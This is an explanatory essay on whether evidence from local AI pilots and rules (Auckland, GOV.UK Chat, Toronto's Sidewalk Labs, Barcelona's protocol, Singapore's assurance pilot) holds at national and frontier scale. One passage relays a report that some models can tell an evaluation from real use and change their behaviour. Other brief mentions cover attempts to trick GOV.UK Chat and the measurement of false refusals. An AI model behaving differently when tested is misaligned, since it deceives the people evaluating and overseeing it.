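# Do lessons from local AI deployments hold at national and frontier scale? How to judge the evidence

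## What a local AI project can teach, and why scale is a problem

Governments often try AI on a small scale before they commit to it. A city council gives an assistant to some residents, an agency tests a tool in one office, or a city writes rules for the software its departments use. People then cite the results in arguments about national programmes, national laws and sometimes the most advanced AI models. Economists and education researchers have long known that programmes that do well in a trial often do less well afterwards. With AI, the technology may also change between the trial and wider use.

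A typical local project is Ask Auckland Council, an AI assistant that the council of New Zealand's largest city gave to 1,000 residents in February 2026. The group was representative of the city's population. Residents use the assistant to report graffiti, illegal dumping, roaming dogs, missed bin collections and noisy parties. They describe the problem in ordinary language or upload a photo, and the assistant asks follow-up questions and writes the report. According to Auckland Council's *New AI assistant for fast, easy problem reporting* (2026), 80% of users found it easy, against 42% for the existing channels, and in April the council opened it to everyone. By 20 June residents had used it for more than 4,000 reports. Auckland Council's *Council AI tool saves Aucklanders up to nine minutes per request* (2026) reports that using the assistant saves eight to nine minutes compared with calling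 the contact centre.

Suppose a minister in the same country must decide whether every public agency should offer something similar. The pilot is useful evidence, but how useful depends on what the minister hopes to learn from it.

### Performance, rules and consent

Auckland's published figures measure how much time the assistant saves and how many people find it easy to use. They cover a handful of complaints about streets, bins and neighbours from people in one city.

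A local project can also teach how well the rules and institutions around an AI system work. Any assistant depends on a contract with a supplier, a budget, somebody who corrects the source material and a procedure for wrong answers, and these can work well or badly whatever the accuracy score. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), a paper on AI in public agencies, draws on earlier work that warns against moving a system to a new setting without rebuilding the organisational support around it. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026), which describes a training tool for emergency call-takers, reports a similar conclusion from research on public agencies, that success in a pilot rarely carries over directly unless governance, daily workflow and long-term maintenance are in place. Both papers are relaying the conclusions of earlier studies, and neither gives a rate at which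 transfers fail.

Public consent is harder to judge from a pilot. It means that the people a system affects accept its use on terms they understand. Satisfaction scores are weak evidence of consent because they come from people who used the tool, and residents who object to the idea will probably have phoned instead.

Each of these lessons can apply elsewhere without the others. Software that recognises a dumped mattress in Auckland will probably recognise one in Wellington, but a national service spans many agencies and has no equivalent to Auckland's single council with a single contact centre. New Zealand's central government piloted an assistant on the Govt.nz website, and Britain's Government Digital Service ran two pilots of its assistant, GOV.UK Chat. The tools and source material differed, yet Govt.nz's *Lessons unlocked* and the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing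 GOV.UK Chat* (2026) both report that users valued being able to check an answer against its source. A requirement to show sources may therefore suit a third country better than either team's performance figures would. An Aucklander who willingly sends the council a photo of rubbish has not consented to discuss a benefits claim with a machine, and people in other cities have not consented to either.

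### Going national and going to the frontier

Here, a local case is an AI project, pilot or rule confined to one city, agency or small group of users, like Auckland's project. The target is the larger setting where someone wants to apply the lesson. A pilot is a limited use of a system with real users, meant to inform a decision on wider use.

Researchers judge such a study on two grounds. Internal validity is whether the result is true of the place and people studied. For trials that give AI to some participants and withhold it from others, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes this as whether the difference between the groups comes from the AI. Auckland's comparison is open to doubt here because the council published the 80% and the 42% without saying whether the same people gave both ratings. External validity is whether the result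 holds for other places, people, times or scales. According to the guidelines, a finding from one version of a model, on a narrow task, with participants who are used to AI, may not hold for a different model, task or group, so a single study is informative only "about a specific configuration". Even a flawless trial in Auckland could leave the minister unsure whether the result would hold in a rural district.

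The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use, and the developer is the one that trained the model. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body, including a public authority, that uses an AI system under its own authority. Anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name counts as a "provider" under the same article, so a European council with its own branded assistant could be both. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, able to do a wide range of tasks, that is among the most capable at a given time. No single number defines that frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. It does not reflect what the model learns in the later stage, when developers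 teach it to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant.

When a government takes a local tool national, the number and variety of users change. People asked GOV.UK Chat about 26,000 questions in its two pilots, and the Government Digital Service's latest accuracy figure is 90%. Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, according to Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*. If the assistant answered 50,000 questions a day at the same accuracy, about 5,000 answers a day would fall short, many of them incomplete rather than plainly wrong. The tool would be no worse than in the pilot, but the department would need a way to deal with the consequences. A wider variety of users may also expose errors that a pilot misses. Horton relays a report that the tax expert Dan Neidle got misleading answers about childcare thresholds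 and capital gains tax, and few ordinary pilot participants would know enough to notice such errors.

Moving from a local project to the frontier also changes the technology. The boundary isn't sharp, since GOV.UK Chat already runs on Anthropic's Claude models and the Government Digital Service built it so that newer models can replace them. But the service limits the model to questions about government guidance. Lessons about a frontier model have to cover everything users can get it to do, and a pilot that limits a model to questions about bin collections tests almost none of that.

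### What each stage of testing can establish

Officials use the word "pilot" for different kinds of exercise. Steven Miller, an emeritus professor of information systems at Singapore Management University, interviewed ten people for the United Nations about public-sector digital projects and found that they used "test", "sandbox", "pilot" and "deploy" in different senses. His paper, *Lessons Learned from Sandboxing, Piloting and Policy Experimentation with AI* (Miller, 2025), gives his own views, not the UN's, and sorts the work into four phases.

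| Phase | Who uses the system | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Technical testing and validation | The development team only | Whether the model's outputs are accurate on test data, and whether the application works, is secure and protects data |
| Sandbox testing and validation | Project members, then friendly experts who stand in for users, then a screened sample of invited users | Whether people can use it for the intended tasks, where it conflicts with existing law, and how the rules might change |
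| Field pilot testing and validation | A restricted sample of real users, unscreened and possibly malicious | Reliability, response time and running costs in real conditions, and whether the system brings the benefits that justified it |
| Operational usage | Everyone the service is for | Whether the benefits last, and still justify the costs, as users become more numerous and diverse |

The difference between a sandbox and a field pilot matters most for the minister, because people call both of them pilots. In a sandbox, the organisers choose the participants, shield them from real losses, and often persuade the regulator to relax or suspend some rules for the duration. A good result there was achieved under rules that do not apply to the general public. In a field pilot, nobody controls what the participants do, and Miller's "untame" users take part. During Britain's two GOV.UK Chat pilots,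 people made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving inappropriate answers. The Government Digital Service says all of them failed.

Auckland's trial falls somewhere between the two. The council invited a chosen group, as in a sandbox, but the group used the assistant in real situations, and the council had already run a trial among its own staff. Miller admits that few projects move neatly through the phases and that some have no formal sandbox, but he insists that no major public AI project should go straight from technical testing into operation. A field pilot should last long enough for the effects to appear, which may take weeks for some tools and several years for those that inform serious decisions about people.

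### Why results shrink

Even a well-run field pilot tends to overstate how well a programme will work at scale. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2017), in *What Can We Learn from Experiments?*, say that effects found in small studies commonly shrink substantially at the scale that interests policymakers. Al-Ubaydli and List (2024), in *Will It Scale?*, trace this loss, which List calls "voltage drop", to five causes.

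A local result may fail to hold at scale because it was a false positive, meaning it arose by chance. One example is D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education), an American programme meant to steer schoolchildren away from drugs. An early study in Honolulu found that it worked and put the chance of a false positive at 2%. The government expanded the programme, but later studies found that it did not work. Either the Honolulu researchers had made an error or their result was a false positive.

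Even when trials have a 2% false-positive rate, a much larger share of apparent successes can be spurious. Suppose researchers test 100 programmes, of which only ten work, and their trials detect eight of the ten. About two of the 90 useless programmes will also look successful, so roughly one apparent success in five is spurious. If officials expand only the apparent successes, they will still expand the useless ones among them.

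Later researchers judge the original D.A.R.E. curriculum slightly more favourably than Al-Ubaydli and List do. *D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum* reports a consensus that its effects were neutral or small and positive. The organisation's scientific advisers recommended a different curriculum in 2012. Despite the original's weak results, D.A.R.E. has remained widespread, and police agencies still deliver its programmes to more than 1.2 million American pupils.

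Small samples mislead in AI pilots too. The Government Digital Service reports that 73% of surveyed app users found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. Its app study analysed 45 survey responses, and those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45. If the percentages come from that survey, the 73% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either side from chance alone. Differences between users who chose to reply and those who didn't could add bias.

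Another cause is unrepresentative participants. Households that volunteer for an energy-saving trial are often those keenest to save energy, so they respond more than their neighbours would. The GOV.UK app pilot recruited its 641 users through TestFlight, Apple's channel for trying unfinished apps, so they were all iPhone owners willing to install test software. Auckland did better by matching its 1,000 residents to the city's population, although people of the same age and background can still differ in their interest in AI.

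A pilot's setting can be unrepresentative even when its participants are representative. Al-Ubaydli and List describe a smart thermostat that was expected to save a lot of energy on its best settings but did not do so at scale, because most customers undid those settings. A government assistant depends in a similar way on its source material. Govt.nz found that its assistant struggled wherever the underlying web pages were outdated or inconsistent. A pilot that uses well-maintained pages will do better than a national service that uses pages from across government.

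Another problem is spillovers, where a programme helps the people in it at the expense of others. In a small experiment in Seattle, List and colleagues gave some Uber riders a $5 coupon. Those riders took more trips than the rest, and the extra earnings covered the discount. When a larger group of riders got the coupon, there were too few drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and demand fell overall. The early result was true of the riders in the experiment, but it depended on most of the city not having a coupon. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) found a similar effect among drivers in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*. After Uber raised fares, drivers worked more hours but spent a smaller share of them carrying passengers, partly because they were taking business from one another.

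Something similar could happen in Auckland. An easier way to report dumped rubbish should produce more reports, and unless the council also adds crews or speeds up their work, everyone may wait longer, including people who still report by phone. The council is trying to speed up its internal processes. A trial with 1,000 residents would hardly have given the crews enough extra work to reveal the problem.

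The last cause is rising unit costs. Al-Ubaydli and List imagine a small trial of Chinese lessons in Saudi Arabia, which is cheap because a few qualified teachers already live there. Lessons for every child would mean paying many more to relocate. An AI assistant avoids some of this increase, since one more user costs little and some of the roughly NZ$1 million that Auckland Council had invested in its assistant by mid-February 2026 would not need spending twice. But it also depends on people, who are scarce. Govt.nz concluded that agencies would have to clean up their content, keep it current and remove duplication between them. This work grows with every agency that joins.

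The evidence for these causes comes mostly from trials of schooling, energy use and ride-hailing, and economists have not settled how much each one matters. In *The Science of Using Science*, Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019) ask other researchers to measure this. The minister can therefore use the list to decide what to check, but not to calculate how much to mark down a local result. AI results can also improve over time. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90%, partly because the underlying models improved, so a minister who had simply marked down the first figure would have underestimated the later accuracy.

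### Cities as laboratories, and two doubts

Supporters of AI localism, the idea that cities should make and try out their own AI rules, see cities as laboratories that try different things at modest cost and copy what works from one another. Miller offers some support for this view, observing that researchers can compare field pilots in places with different rules, whereas changing the rules partway through a single pilot is hard.

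The economists' work supports a more sceptical view, that pilots overstate the benefits of a wider rollout. If so, the minister should expect a smaller benefit nationally than in Auckland, and should find out why the pilot went well before paying to expand it.

Others hold that frontier AI is a different problem, and that a city's experience has little bearing on it. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international expert review, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. That would make good behaviour in a pilot poor evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Some respond that much of the risk comes from how organisations use a model, which a city is well placed to observe.

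## Establish what the local case shows: Toronto, Barcelona and Singapore

Before considering whether a city's experience applies elsewhere, the minister can ask what the organisers proposed, what they built and what anyone measured, a step people often skip. The answers limit which lessons the case can support. A lesson about performance needs a system that ran and a record of how well it worked. A lesson about rules needs rules that officials applied to real decisions, or a good account of the problems that missing rules caused. A lesson about consent needs people who understood the terms and could have refused them.

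Few cases supply all of this. Toronto planned a district full of sensors, but it was never built. Barcelona wrote rules for its own software, and Singapore arranged for specialist firms to test AI applications developed by other organisations.

### Toronto: a district that nobody built

In October 2017 Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, announced that Sidewalk Labs would help create a new kind of neighbourhood on Toronto's eastern waterfront. Sidewalk Labs was a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its public partner was Waterfront Toronto, a corporation that the city, the province of Ontario and the federal government had set up in 2001 to redevelop the lakeshore. The site on offer, Quayside, covered 12 acres.

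The winning bid went well beyond those 12 acres and set out a vision for all 800 acres of the eastern waterfront. Botero Arcila, in *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable* (2025), describes a 200-page proposal with modular buildings, robots that would carry rubbish through underground channels, sensors in walls and concrete, and thermostats that would predict when people were at home. The sensors were central to the scheme. According to *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons?* (2023), a book chapter that draws on 17 interviews with company staff, officials, privacy lawyers and opponents, Sidewalk Labs wanted to replace much of the ordinary zoning and building code with an "outcome-based code". Ontario's rules keep most industry out of residential streets. Under the company's code, a workshop could open next to flats, and its owner would pay a fine if the sensors showed it broke the limits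 on pollution or other nuisances.

Waterfront Toronto had a narrow remit for a plan like this. Its founding law required it to raise the value of the land, open up the shore and attract private investors. It could not borrow or raise revenue. Freedom-of-information law did not cover it, and a board ran it at some distance from the three governments that owned it. The arrangement had worked well enough for parks and flood defences. Botero Arcila argues that the corporation had neither the expertise nor the authority to decide who could collect data from people in a public place. The City of Toronto kept its power over zoning but would review the plan only after the corporation had approved it.

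The way Waterfront Toronto chose its partner made matters worse. Ontario's auditor general found that Waterfront Toronto's staff had frequent contact with Sidewalk Labs before the call for proposals. According to *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons?*, some of them helped the company prepare its bid, which broke the rules on open competition. The board then had three days to review the deal, because the prime minister's office wanted a quick decision. For the first eight months the partners shared no project documents with the province or the city.

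A year after the announcement, Sidewalk Labs proposed a data trust to govern "urban data", its term for information that sensors and other devices gathered in Quayside. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property and must manage it in the interests of other people. Similarly, an independent body would control the urban data under a charter. Anyone who wanted to collect or use the data, including Sidewalk Labs, would first have to submit an assessment of the effects. Data that no longer identified individuals would be free for everyone to use. Botero Arcila considers the proposal close to the best thinking of the time but also abstract and experimental, and knows of no city where such an arrangement has succeeded.

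Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who was advising the company, resigned in October 2018 after a dispute about deleting personal details at the point of collection. Opponents launched the #BlockSidewalk campaign in February 2019. In April the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued all three governments, arguing that Waterfront Toronto had no power to make privacy law and that nobody can obtain meaningful consent from people who are out in public. Ontario's serving privacy commissioner, Brian Beamish, wrote that the city needed a clearer role and that the province should modernise its laws. Other critics pointed out that Canadian law had no category called "urban data".

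In June 2019 Sidewalk Labs published its full plan, which was about 1,500 pages long and covered 190 acres. In October Waterfront Toronto's board voted to continue, but with large cuts. The company went back to the original 12 acres, gave up the data trust, and agreed to follow existing privacy law and store the public data in Canada. It withdrew in May 2020, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

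Nobody built the district, so nobody knows whether the thermostats would have saved energy or the robots would have kept the streets clean. Toronto therefore provides no evidence about how well AI performs, and people who cite the failure of one company's plan as proof that AI in cities fails are mistaken.

We can learn far more from the case about rules. An auditor's investigation, a court filing, a regulator's letter and years of public documents together show how a public body came to negotiate over powers it did not have. This material is unusually good because auditors can demand papers that journalists and academics cannot get.

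The evidence on consent is more mixed than accounts of a public revolt suggest. In a 2019 poll that Botero Arcila reports, about 55% of Torontonians supported the project, 17% opposed it and the rest had no opinion. But the poll came before the company published its full plan, so respondents could not judge the full terms. About 11,000 people had visited the company's office and exhibition by mid-2019, which shows interest but not agreement. Even a better poll could not have established consent, because anyone who lived in, worked in or walked through Quayside would have had no way to opt out of the sensors. In such a place consent has to come from elected representatives, as the civil liberties association argued, and Toronto's arrangement kept those representatives at arm's length.

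### Why Sidewalk Labs left

How much the minister can learn from Toronto depends partly on why the project ended, and people disagree about that.

Sidewalk Labs blamed the pandemic for its withdrawal. The timing fits, since it left only a few months after the pandemic began, when nobody knew what city property would be worth. But a company leaving an unpopular project has reason to choose an explanation that embarrasses nobody. *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons?* reports that the company hoped to attract $3.9 billion in financing, including $900 million for buildings and infrastructure and $400 million to extend the subway. Those sums would have been hard to raise in May 2020, but the board had already cut the plan back seven months earlier.

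Opponents credited their own campaign for the cancellation, which the civil liberties association and #BlockSidewalk called "a victory for privacy and democracy". Their claim is only partly convincing, because the project survived more than a year of organised opposition and the board voted to continue it at the height of the dispute. But the campaigners probably did a great deal to shrink the project. In return for its money, the company had wanted 190 acres at a discount, intellectual property and licensing rights in the data, and payments for its advice and engineering. After October 2019 most of the land was no longer on offer, which presumably removed much of the expected profit.

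Botero Arcila accepts that fear of surveillance drove the politics but argues that the project failed, and perhaps had to fail, because no suitable law existed. Privacy law in Canada and elsewhere assumes that an identifiable person can agree or refuse to hand over personal data. This makes little sense for a sensor in a pavement, which records everyone who passes and may record nothing that counts as personal. So the company had to invent its own rules, and nobody had clear authority to approve them. The argument explains why Sidewalk Labs could not reassure people, even with a fairly careful proposal. It explains less well why the project failed when it did, since the same legal gaps existed in 2017, when the company signed up, and in October 2019, when the board voted to continue.

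*Can a Smart City Exist as Commons?* makes the stronger claim that failure was inevitable because the project's leaders put Alphabet's profits ahead of everything else. The company's demands support the point about profit, but "inevitable" seems too strong for a project that still had the board's approval, the mayor's goodwill and majority support in the only citywide poll that either study cites.

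These explanations are more compatible than the debate over them suggests. Gaps in the law left the company to write its own rules. Those rules and the secretive selection turned well-organised residents against it, and their opposition helped to shrink the project. When the pandemic arrived, the company had much less to lose by leaving. The documents support every step well except the last, which is a guess because only Sidewalk Labs' own calculations from early 2020 could show how much the pandemic mattered.

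The auditor's findings about favouritism and haste hold whichever explanation is right, even if the pandemic alone ended the project. A minister can safely conclude that a development corporation should not choose a data partner behind closed doors. The advice to pass data laws before signing contracts is less well supported, because it assumes that the missing laws did serious damage. That assumption is plausible, but it rests on one failed project, and nobody tried the same project in a country with better laws.

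Toronto's experience affected governments above and around it, although the causal links are less clear than some accounts imply. *Can a Smart City Exist as Commons?* attributes several reforms to the project's collapse: proposed amendments to Canada's data protection law, a provincial platform that gave researchers access to Covid-19 health data, and the city's Digital Infrastructure Plan, which tells departments to favour open-source products and technology that city staff can maintain. But Botero Arcila shows that the city was already working on its plan during the dispute, so the controversy may have prompted it, rather than the collapse. The pandemic would also have been reason enough to build the health platform.

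### Barcelona: rules for the city's own software

Barcelona's city council adopted a strategy for ethical AI in April 2021 and in December 2022 approved a protocol to put it into practice. The protocol, *Definició de metodologies de treball i protocols* (Ajuntament de Barcelona, 2022), sets out what a department must do from the first idea for an AI system until the system is shut down.

| Stage | What the protocol requires | Which systems |
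|---|---|---|
| Request | The department explains the need, any alternatives it considered, the data involved and the possible harms | All |
| Risk rating | The AI office in the council's IT institute rates the risk within two weeks; the council refuses any system whose risk is unacceptable | All |
| Impact study | An outside advisory council studies the effects on people's rights within three weeks | High-risk |
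| Tender | Contract clauses cover data quality and give the council the rights over the data | All |
| Tender | Further clauses cover the system's quality, transparency and ability to explain its results | High-risk; others as far as possible |
| Operation | The supplier manages risks under a written strategy, and an independent body audits the system every year | High-risk |
| Retirement | The supplier destroys personal data, and the department reports on how the system did | All |

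A high-risk system is roughly one that directly affects people's fundamental rights, for instance by helping to decide who gets a job, a school place or an essential public service. If the yearly audit finds failings, the supplier must fix them by a deadline the council sets or face penalties under the contract. The supplier also pays to meet these requirements.

Barcelona City Council's English announcement, *Protocol for incorporating artificial intelligence into all municipal services*, describes the protocol as applying to any algorithmic system the council promotes. The early steps do apply that widely, but the Catalan text adds that most safeguards make sense only where a system could harm people, and that the council will apply them systematically only to high-risk systems. Someone who copied the protocol from the announcement could easily expect much more scrutiny than an ordinary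 system would get.

Even for high-risk systems, the advisory council has limited power. The department that asked for the system must wait for the council's study, but it decides whether to go ahead and which of the recommendations to put in the tender. The protocol allows only three weeks for the study so as not to slow down purchasing, which is not long to investigate a tool that affects, for example, who receives social care.

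Pilots take a different route. Barcelona Innova Lab lets companies test products in the city's streets before they go on sale. The council doesn't buy these systems, so there is no tender. Instead, companies answer a call with strict entry criteria and sign an agreement with safeguards modelled on the standard contract clauses. For a high-risk pilot, Ajuntament de Barcelona says only that the criteria may include an assessment by the advisory council. A high-risk product could therefore go through a street trial without the study it would need before a purchase. Anyone who uses such a trial to support a wider programme should check which route the product took.

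The public register of algorithms should show each system's purpose, data, risks, audit reports and ways to complain. In January 2023, Ajuntament de Barcelona's *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* announced a common model for such registers, which the city had developed with Rotterdam, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Bologna, Brussels and Sofia. The model was due to come into use that year. Catalonia's regional government has published its own register, according to Consorci AOC's *The Government promotes the transparència of algorithms with a new public registry*.

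Under the protocol, the council will publish an impact study only if the system goes on to tender. Suppose the advisory council finds that a proposed system would discriminate against migrants, and the department drops it. The protocol would have worked as intended, but the public would never see the study. This matters for judging the protocol because a register built this way will list the systems that passed and omit the cases where the rules most clearly worked.

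### What Barcelona runs and how well the rules work

The city's current plan, Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Estratègia per a l'adopció ètica, democràtica i sostenible de la intel·ligència artificial* (2026), describes several systems. The best documented is MARIO, which works inside the council's complaints system, IRIS, and sorts the complaints and incident reports that residents send in. The city says that half of these used to be sorted wrongly and that MARIO now gets less than 15% wrong.

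That would be a large improvement, but the city doesn't say how many complaints were tested or how it defined a correct category. It also says that restructuring the data was important. If the restructuring merged categories that people used to confuse, the task itself became easier, and some of the gain would have come without any AI. MARIO supports the modest conclusion that software can probably sort a large city's complaints well enough to be useful. Another city with messier categories should not expect 85%.

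Barcelona also uses an algorithm in social services, where mistakes could do more harm. The council trained it on 200,000 interviews to identify the problems in each case and suggest resources that might help, and the city compares its choices with those of professional staff. The description includes no accuracy figure. Agreement with social workers would not show that the tool recommends the right help, because it can learn to imitate their habits whether or not their choices are right. Other systems include chatbots that answer questions about benefits, pilots that automate paperwork for licences and insolvency cases, and a pilot assistant that helps staff draft checks on contract files.

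The social services algorithm would be the best test of the protocol because it seems to fall under the protocol's list of high-risk systems. A published impact study, followed by yearly audits and a record of what changed as a result, would show whether the rules improve anything.

The city's review of its work from 2021 to 2023 lists what it created, including an internal commission, an advisory council, an international observatory, an inventory of possible uses and the protocol itself. This proves that a large council can set up such a system, but not that the system catches bad software. To judge that, the minister would need to know how many requests the IT institute rated high-risk, how often an impact study changed a tender and how many audits found a fault. CIDOB's *Barcelona approves an internal protocol to introduce AI into municipal services* calls the protocol pioneering, but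 CIDOB, a research centre in Barcelona, is the city's partner in the observatory, and its short article describes the rules, not their results.

Progress has also been slower than the early announcements promised. In 2022 the council was still drafting the standard contract clauses that the protocol relies on, and in March 2026 Ajuntament de Barcelona still listed their approval among the 37 actions to come. It also planned to update the design of the register, strengthen the advisory council and develop indicators of whether the strategy is working. Diari Catalunya's *Barcelona to invest 9.4 million euros in ethical AI development* reports the budget for this work but no results yet. The minister can therefore treat Barcelona as a well-documented design that the city has partly carried out. A country that copied it should expect the contract clauses to follow several years after the paperwork.

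Barcelona offers less on consent than its language about participation suggests. As part of its 2021 strategy, the city set up a pact whose members meet once a year and an advisory council to supervise its systems from outside. The protocol says the council would include academics, civil society organisations and technology companies, while the 2026 strategy describes its members as experts from universities and research centres. Expert review is useful, but it is not the same as agreement from the people whose interviews trained the social services algorithm. The city now plans a list of digital rights, which might include the right to refuse a service personalised by AI and the right to contest an AI decision. If residents gain the right to refuse, the number who use it would be evidence about consent.

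Barcelona's protocol took its risk levels from the European Commission's draft AI Act, so the city's choice of them is not independent support for the law. A national politician who cited Barcelona as proof that the EU's approach works, and that countries should therefore adopt it, would be counting the same idea twice. Other parts of the protocol were also borrowed. The contract clauses follow Amsterdam's model, and the impact study draws on an American framework for public agencies.

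Barcelona's own contribution, and the part worth studying, was to build these pieces into routine public purchasing, so that each safeguard falls due at a particular stage of a contract. The protocol drew on a draft EU law, and the city promised in it to adapt once the EU adopted the final text, which happened in 2024. In March 2026 the city still had to spell out its duties as a provider and a deployer, set a procedure for assessing effects on fundamental rights and arrange to record its high-risk systems in an EU database. A local authority that acts early on a draft law gains practice, but it has to redo some of the work.

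### Singapore: a trial of testing methods

Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. "Assurance" here means that an outside firm checks whether an AI application is reliable. They matched 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

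The organisers were piloting the use of outside testers, not the AI applications themselves. Nine applications were in full use, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. The organisers admitted only applications that were live or meant to go live, and they required technical tests, not checks on paperwork. The testers had to examine the whole application, not just the language model inside it. How much this can teach anyone about frontier models is a separate question.

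*Testing Real-World Generative AI Systems*, the foundation's report on the exercise, explains that each organisation chose the risks that worried it most, and the tester then picked a measure, found or made test data, and decided how to mark the answers. The risks differed greatly between applications. Changi General Hospital has a tool that summarises medical reports, and it was concerned about wrong facts or wrong advice about follow-up checks. Its tester, Softserve, used historical data. MIND Interview screens job candidates, so its tester compared the tool's results by sex and race. A chatbot for utilities and public agencies in Malaysia had to avoid offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities there, which a general test of a language model would be unlikely to cover well.

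The testers wrote questions for each application or deliberately attacked it. They seldom used standard sets of test questions, except to look for harmful content. Some simulated unusual cases. Resaro took 100 ordinary queries to Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant, removed some values and inserted numerical and logical errors, then tested how the assistant handled them. Human reviewers and other language models marked the answers, each in 13 or 14 of the applications. Participants warned that a model used as a judge needs careful design, and that people must check its marks.

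Testers of Changi Airport's virtual assistant measured false refusals, because an assistant that refuses too many questions is useless. The false refusal rate is the share of refused requests that the assistant should have answered. If it refused 100 requests and should have answered 20 of them, the rate would be 20%. The report describes this measure but does not give the score. To interpret the score, readers would also need to know how many proper questions passengers asked, since 20 wrong refusals would be trivial out of 10,000 such questions but serious out of 50.

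IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably helped them to recruit, since a bank or a hospital might hesitate to join if a regulator could see its failures. But it also means that the exercise does not show whether the applications were safe or accurate. A minister who hears that 17 applications "went through" Singapore's programme should not assume that they passed. It is also unclear whether another firm would have reached the same conclusions, because most applications had only one testing firm, and the two firms that worked on the airport's assistant looked at it in different ways.

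Most of these applications were supervised, which also limits the lesson. Twelve of the 17 had a human in the loop, meaning that a person could check or correct the output before it took effect. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and only five dealt with customers or the public. Test methods that suit a draft email for a bank adviser to review may not be strict enough for a service that answers citizens directly. The applications also provide little evidence about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, because only three used a language model to direct such work. The report does advise testers to check the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, and calls this necessary for agents.

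The pilot supports a useful lesson about method. It gives a government a tested list of decisions to make: which risks matter in this setting, what measure would reveal them, where realistic test data will come from and who will mark the answers. It also shows the work involved, since none of the organisations had suitable test data ready and participants found that they needed human experts at every stage. The pilot provides no evidence about consent, because it took place between companies and agencies and did not ask their users.

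Participants asked for ways to share good practice, industry standards on what to test and how, a scheme to accredit testing, and tools to automate more of the work. IMDA first responded with a Starter Kit for testing, which it put out for consultation. An accreditation scheme would help the minister most, because somebody would have to decide what counts as a competent test. If organisations then published their results in a common form, Singapore's method could begin to produce evidence about performance as well.

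The organisers also had a stake in the outcome, because they had set out to promote the outside testing that they concluded was worthwhile. They believed from the start that generative AI can do great good if organisations adopt it at scale, and one of their aims was to lay the foundations of a market for assurance. This is a reasonable policy, and it gives no cause to doubt the account of how the tests worked.

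### A city that is also a state

Singapore is a city of about six million people, but unlike Toronto and Barcelona it is also a sovereign country. This difference affects every lesson about rules. IMDA is a national regulator, so the guidance it writes for the city immediately applies to the whole country. Toronto's council depends on powers that Ontario grants it, and it shared Waterfront Toronto with two other governments, which made it easy for each to leave hard decisions to the others. Barcelona must fit its rules around Catalan, Spanish and European law, and revise them when those laws change.

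Singapore's experience shows what one government can do when it controls the regulator, the public agencies and the law, which may encourage a minister in a small unitary country. But Singapore never has to extend rules from a city to a larger country, so its experience is no evidence that they would still work there. In a federal country, a testing scheme would need the cooperation of states or provinces with their own regulators and budgets. A large unitary country would have to run it across hundreds of local councils, many without the staff to work with a specialist testing firm.

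The foreign participants provide a little evidence that the method would work outside Singapore, since a method that firms in nine jurisdictions could use is unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of Singapore's offices or laws. But they took part as individual organisations, most of them companies, and each had already decided that testing was worth its time. Singapore could not test how a reluctant agency in a poor region would manage with the same method, because it has no such regions.

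## Check whether the local result was inflated

The minister should next check whether the local project's result was too high. The organisers may have run the pilot in places where it was more likely to succeed, a practice called site selection. Officials may have given it extra money and attention during the trial. People may have published the good results and left out the others. Or the measure may be weak, as when staff estimate from memory how many minutes a tool saved them.

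An unrepresentative site and a poorly measured benefit need different remedies. Even a perfectly measured result from a rich, well-run city can mislead a minister if it holds only in similar cities. Better measurement won't fix that, but a second pilot in a more ordinary place would help. If staff guessed at the benefit, the number may be wrong even for the office that ran the trial, so researchers need to measure it again before anyone discusses whether it applies nationally.

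### Pilots in better-off places

The fullest evidence on site selection comes from China and concerns public policy in general, not AI. Since the 1980s the central government has tried out policies in chosen localities before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 official documents to identify 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020, on subjects from carbon trading to farm insurance. The government later adopted about 54% of the policies nationwide. Both this paper and its final version in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Wang and Yang, 2025) conclude that most experiments took place in favourable places, that local politicians made efforts that nobody repeated in the national roll-out, and that the central government did not fully allow for this.

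To test for site selection, Wang and Yang compared economic output per person in participating and non-participating places in the year before each experiment began. Where a province had picked the participating counties, they compared those counties only with others in the same province. The participating places were richer on average in 80.7% of the experiments, compared with the roughly 50% expected if places were chosen at random. The gap was statistically significant in about half of the experiments, compared with about 10% expected under random choice.

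Site selection was also strongly biased towards places with more of the resource that mattered most to the policy. Agricultural experiments went to places with more farm output, and public finance experiments went to places with more revenue. This bias was not official policy. The National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees many of the experiments, wants fairly representative sites because the experiments are meant to inform national reform.

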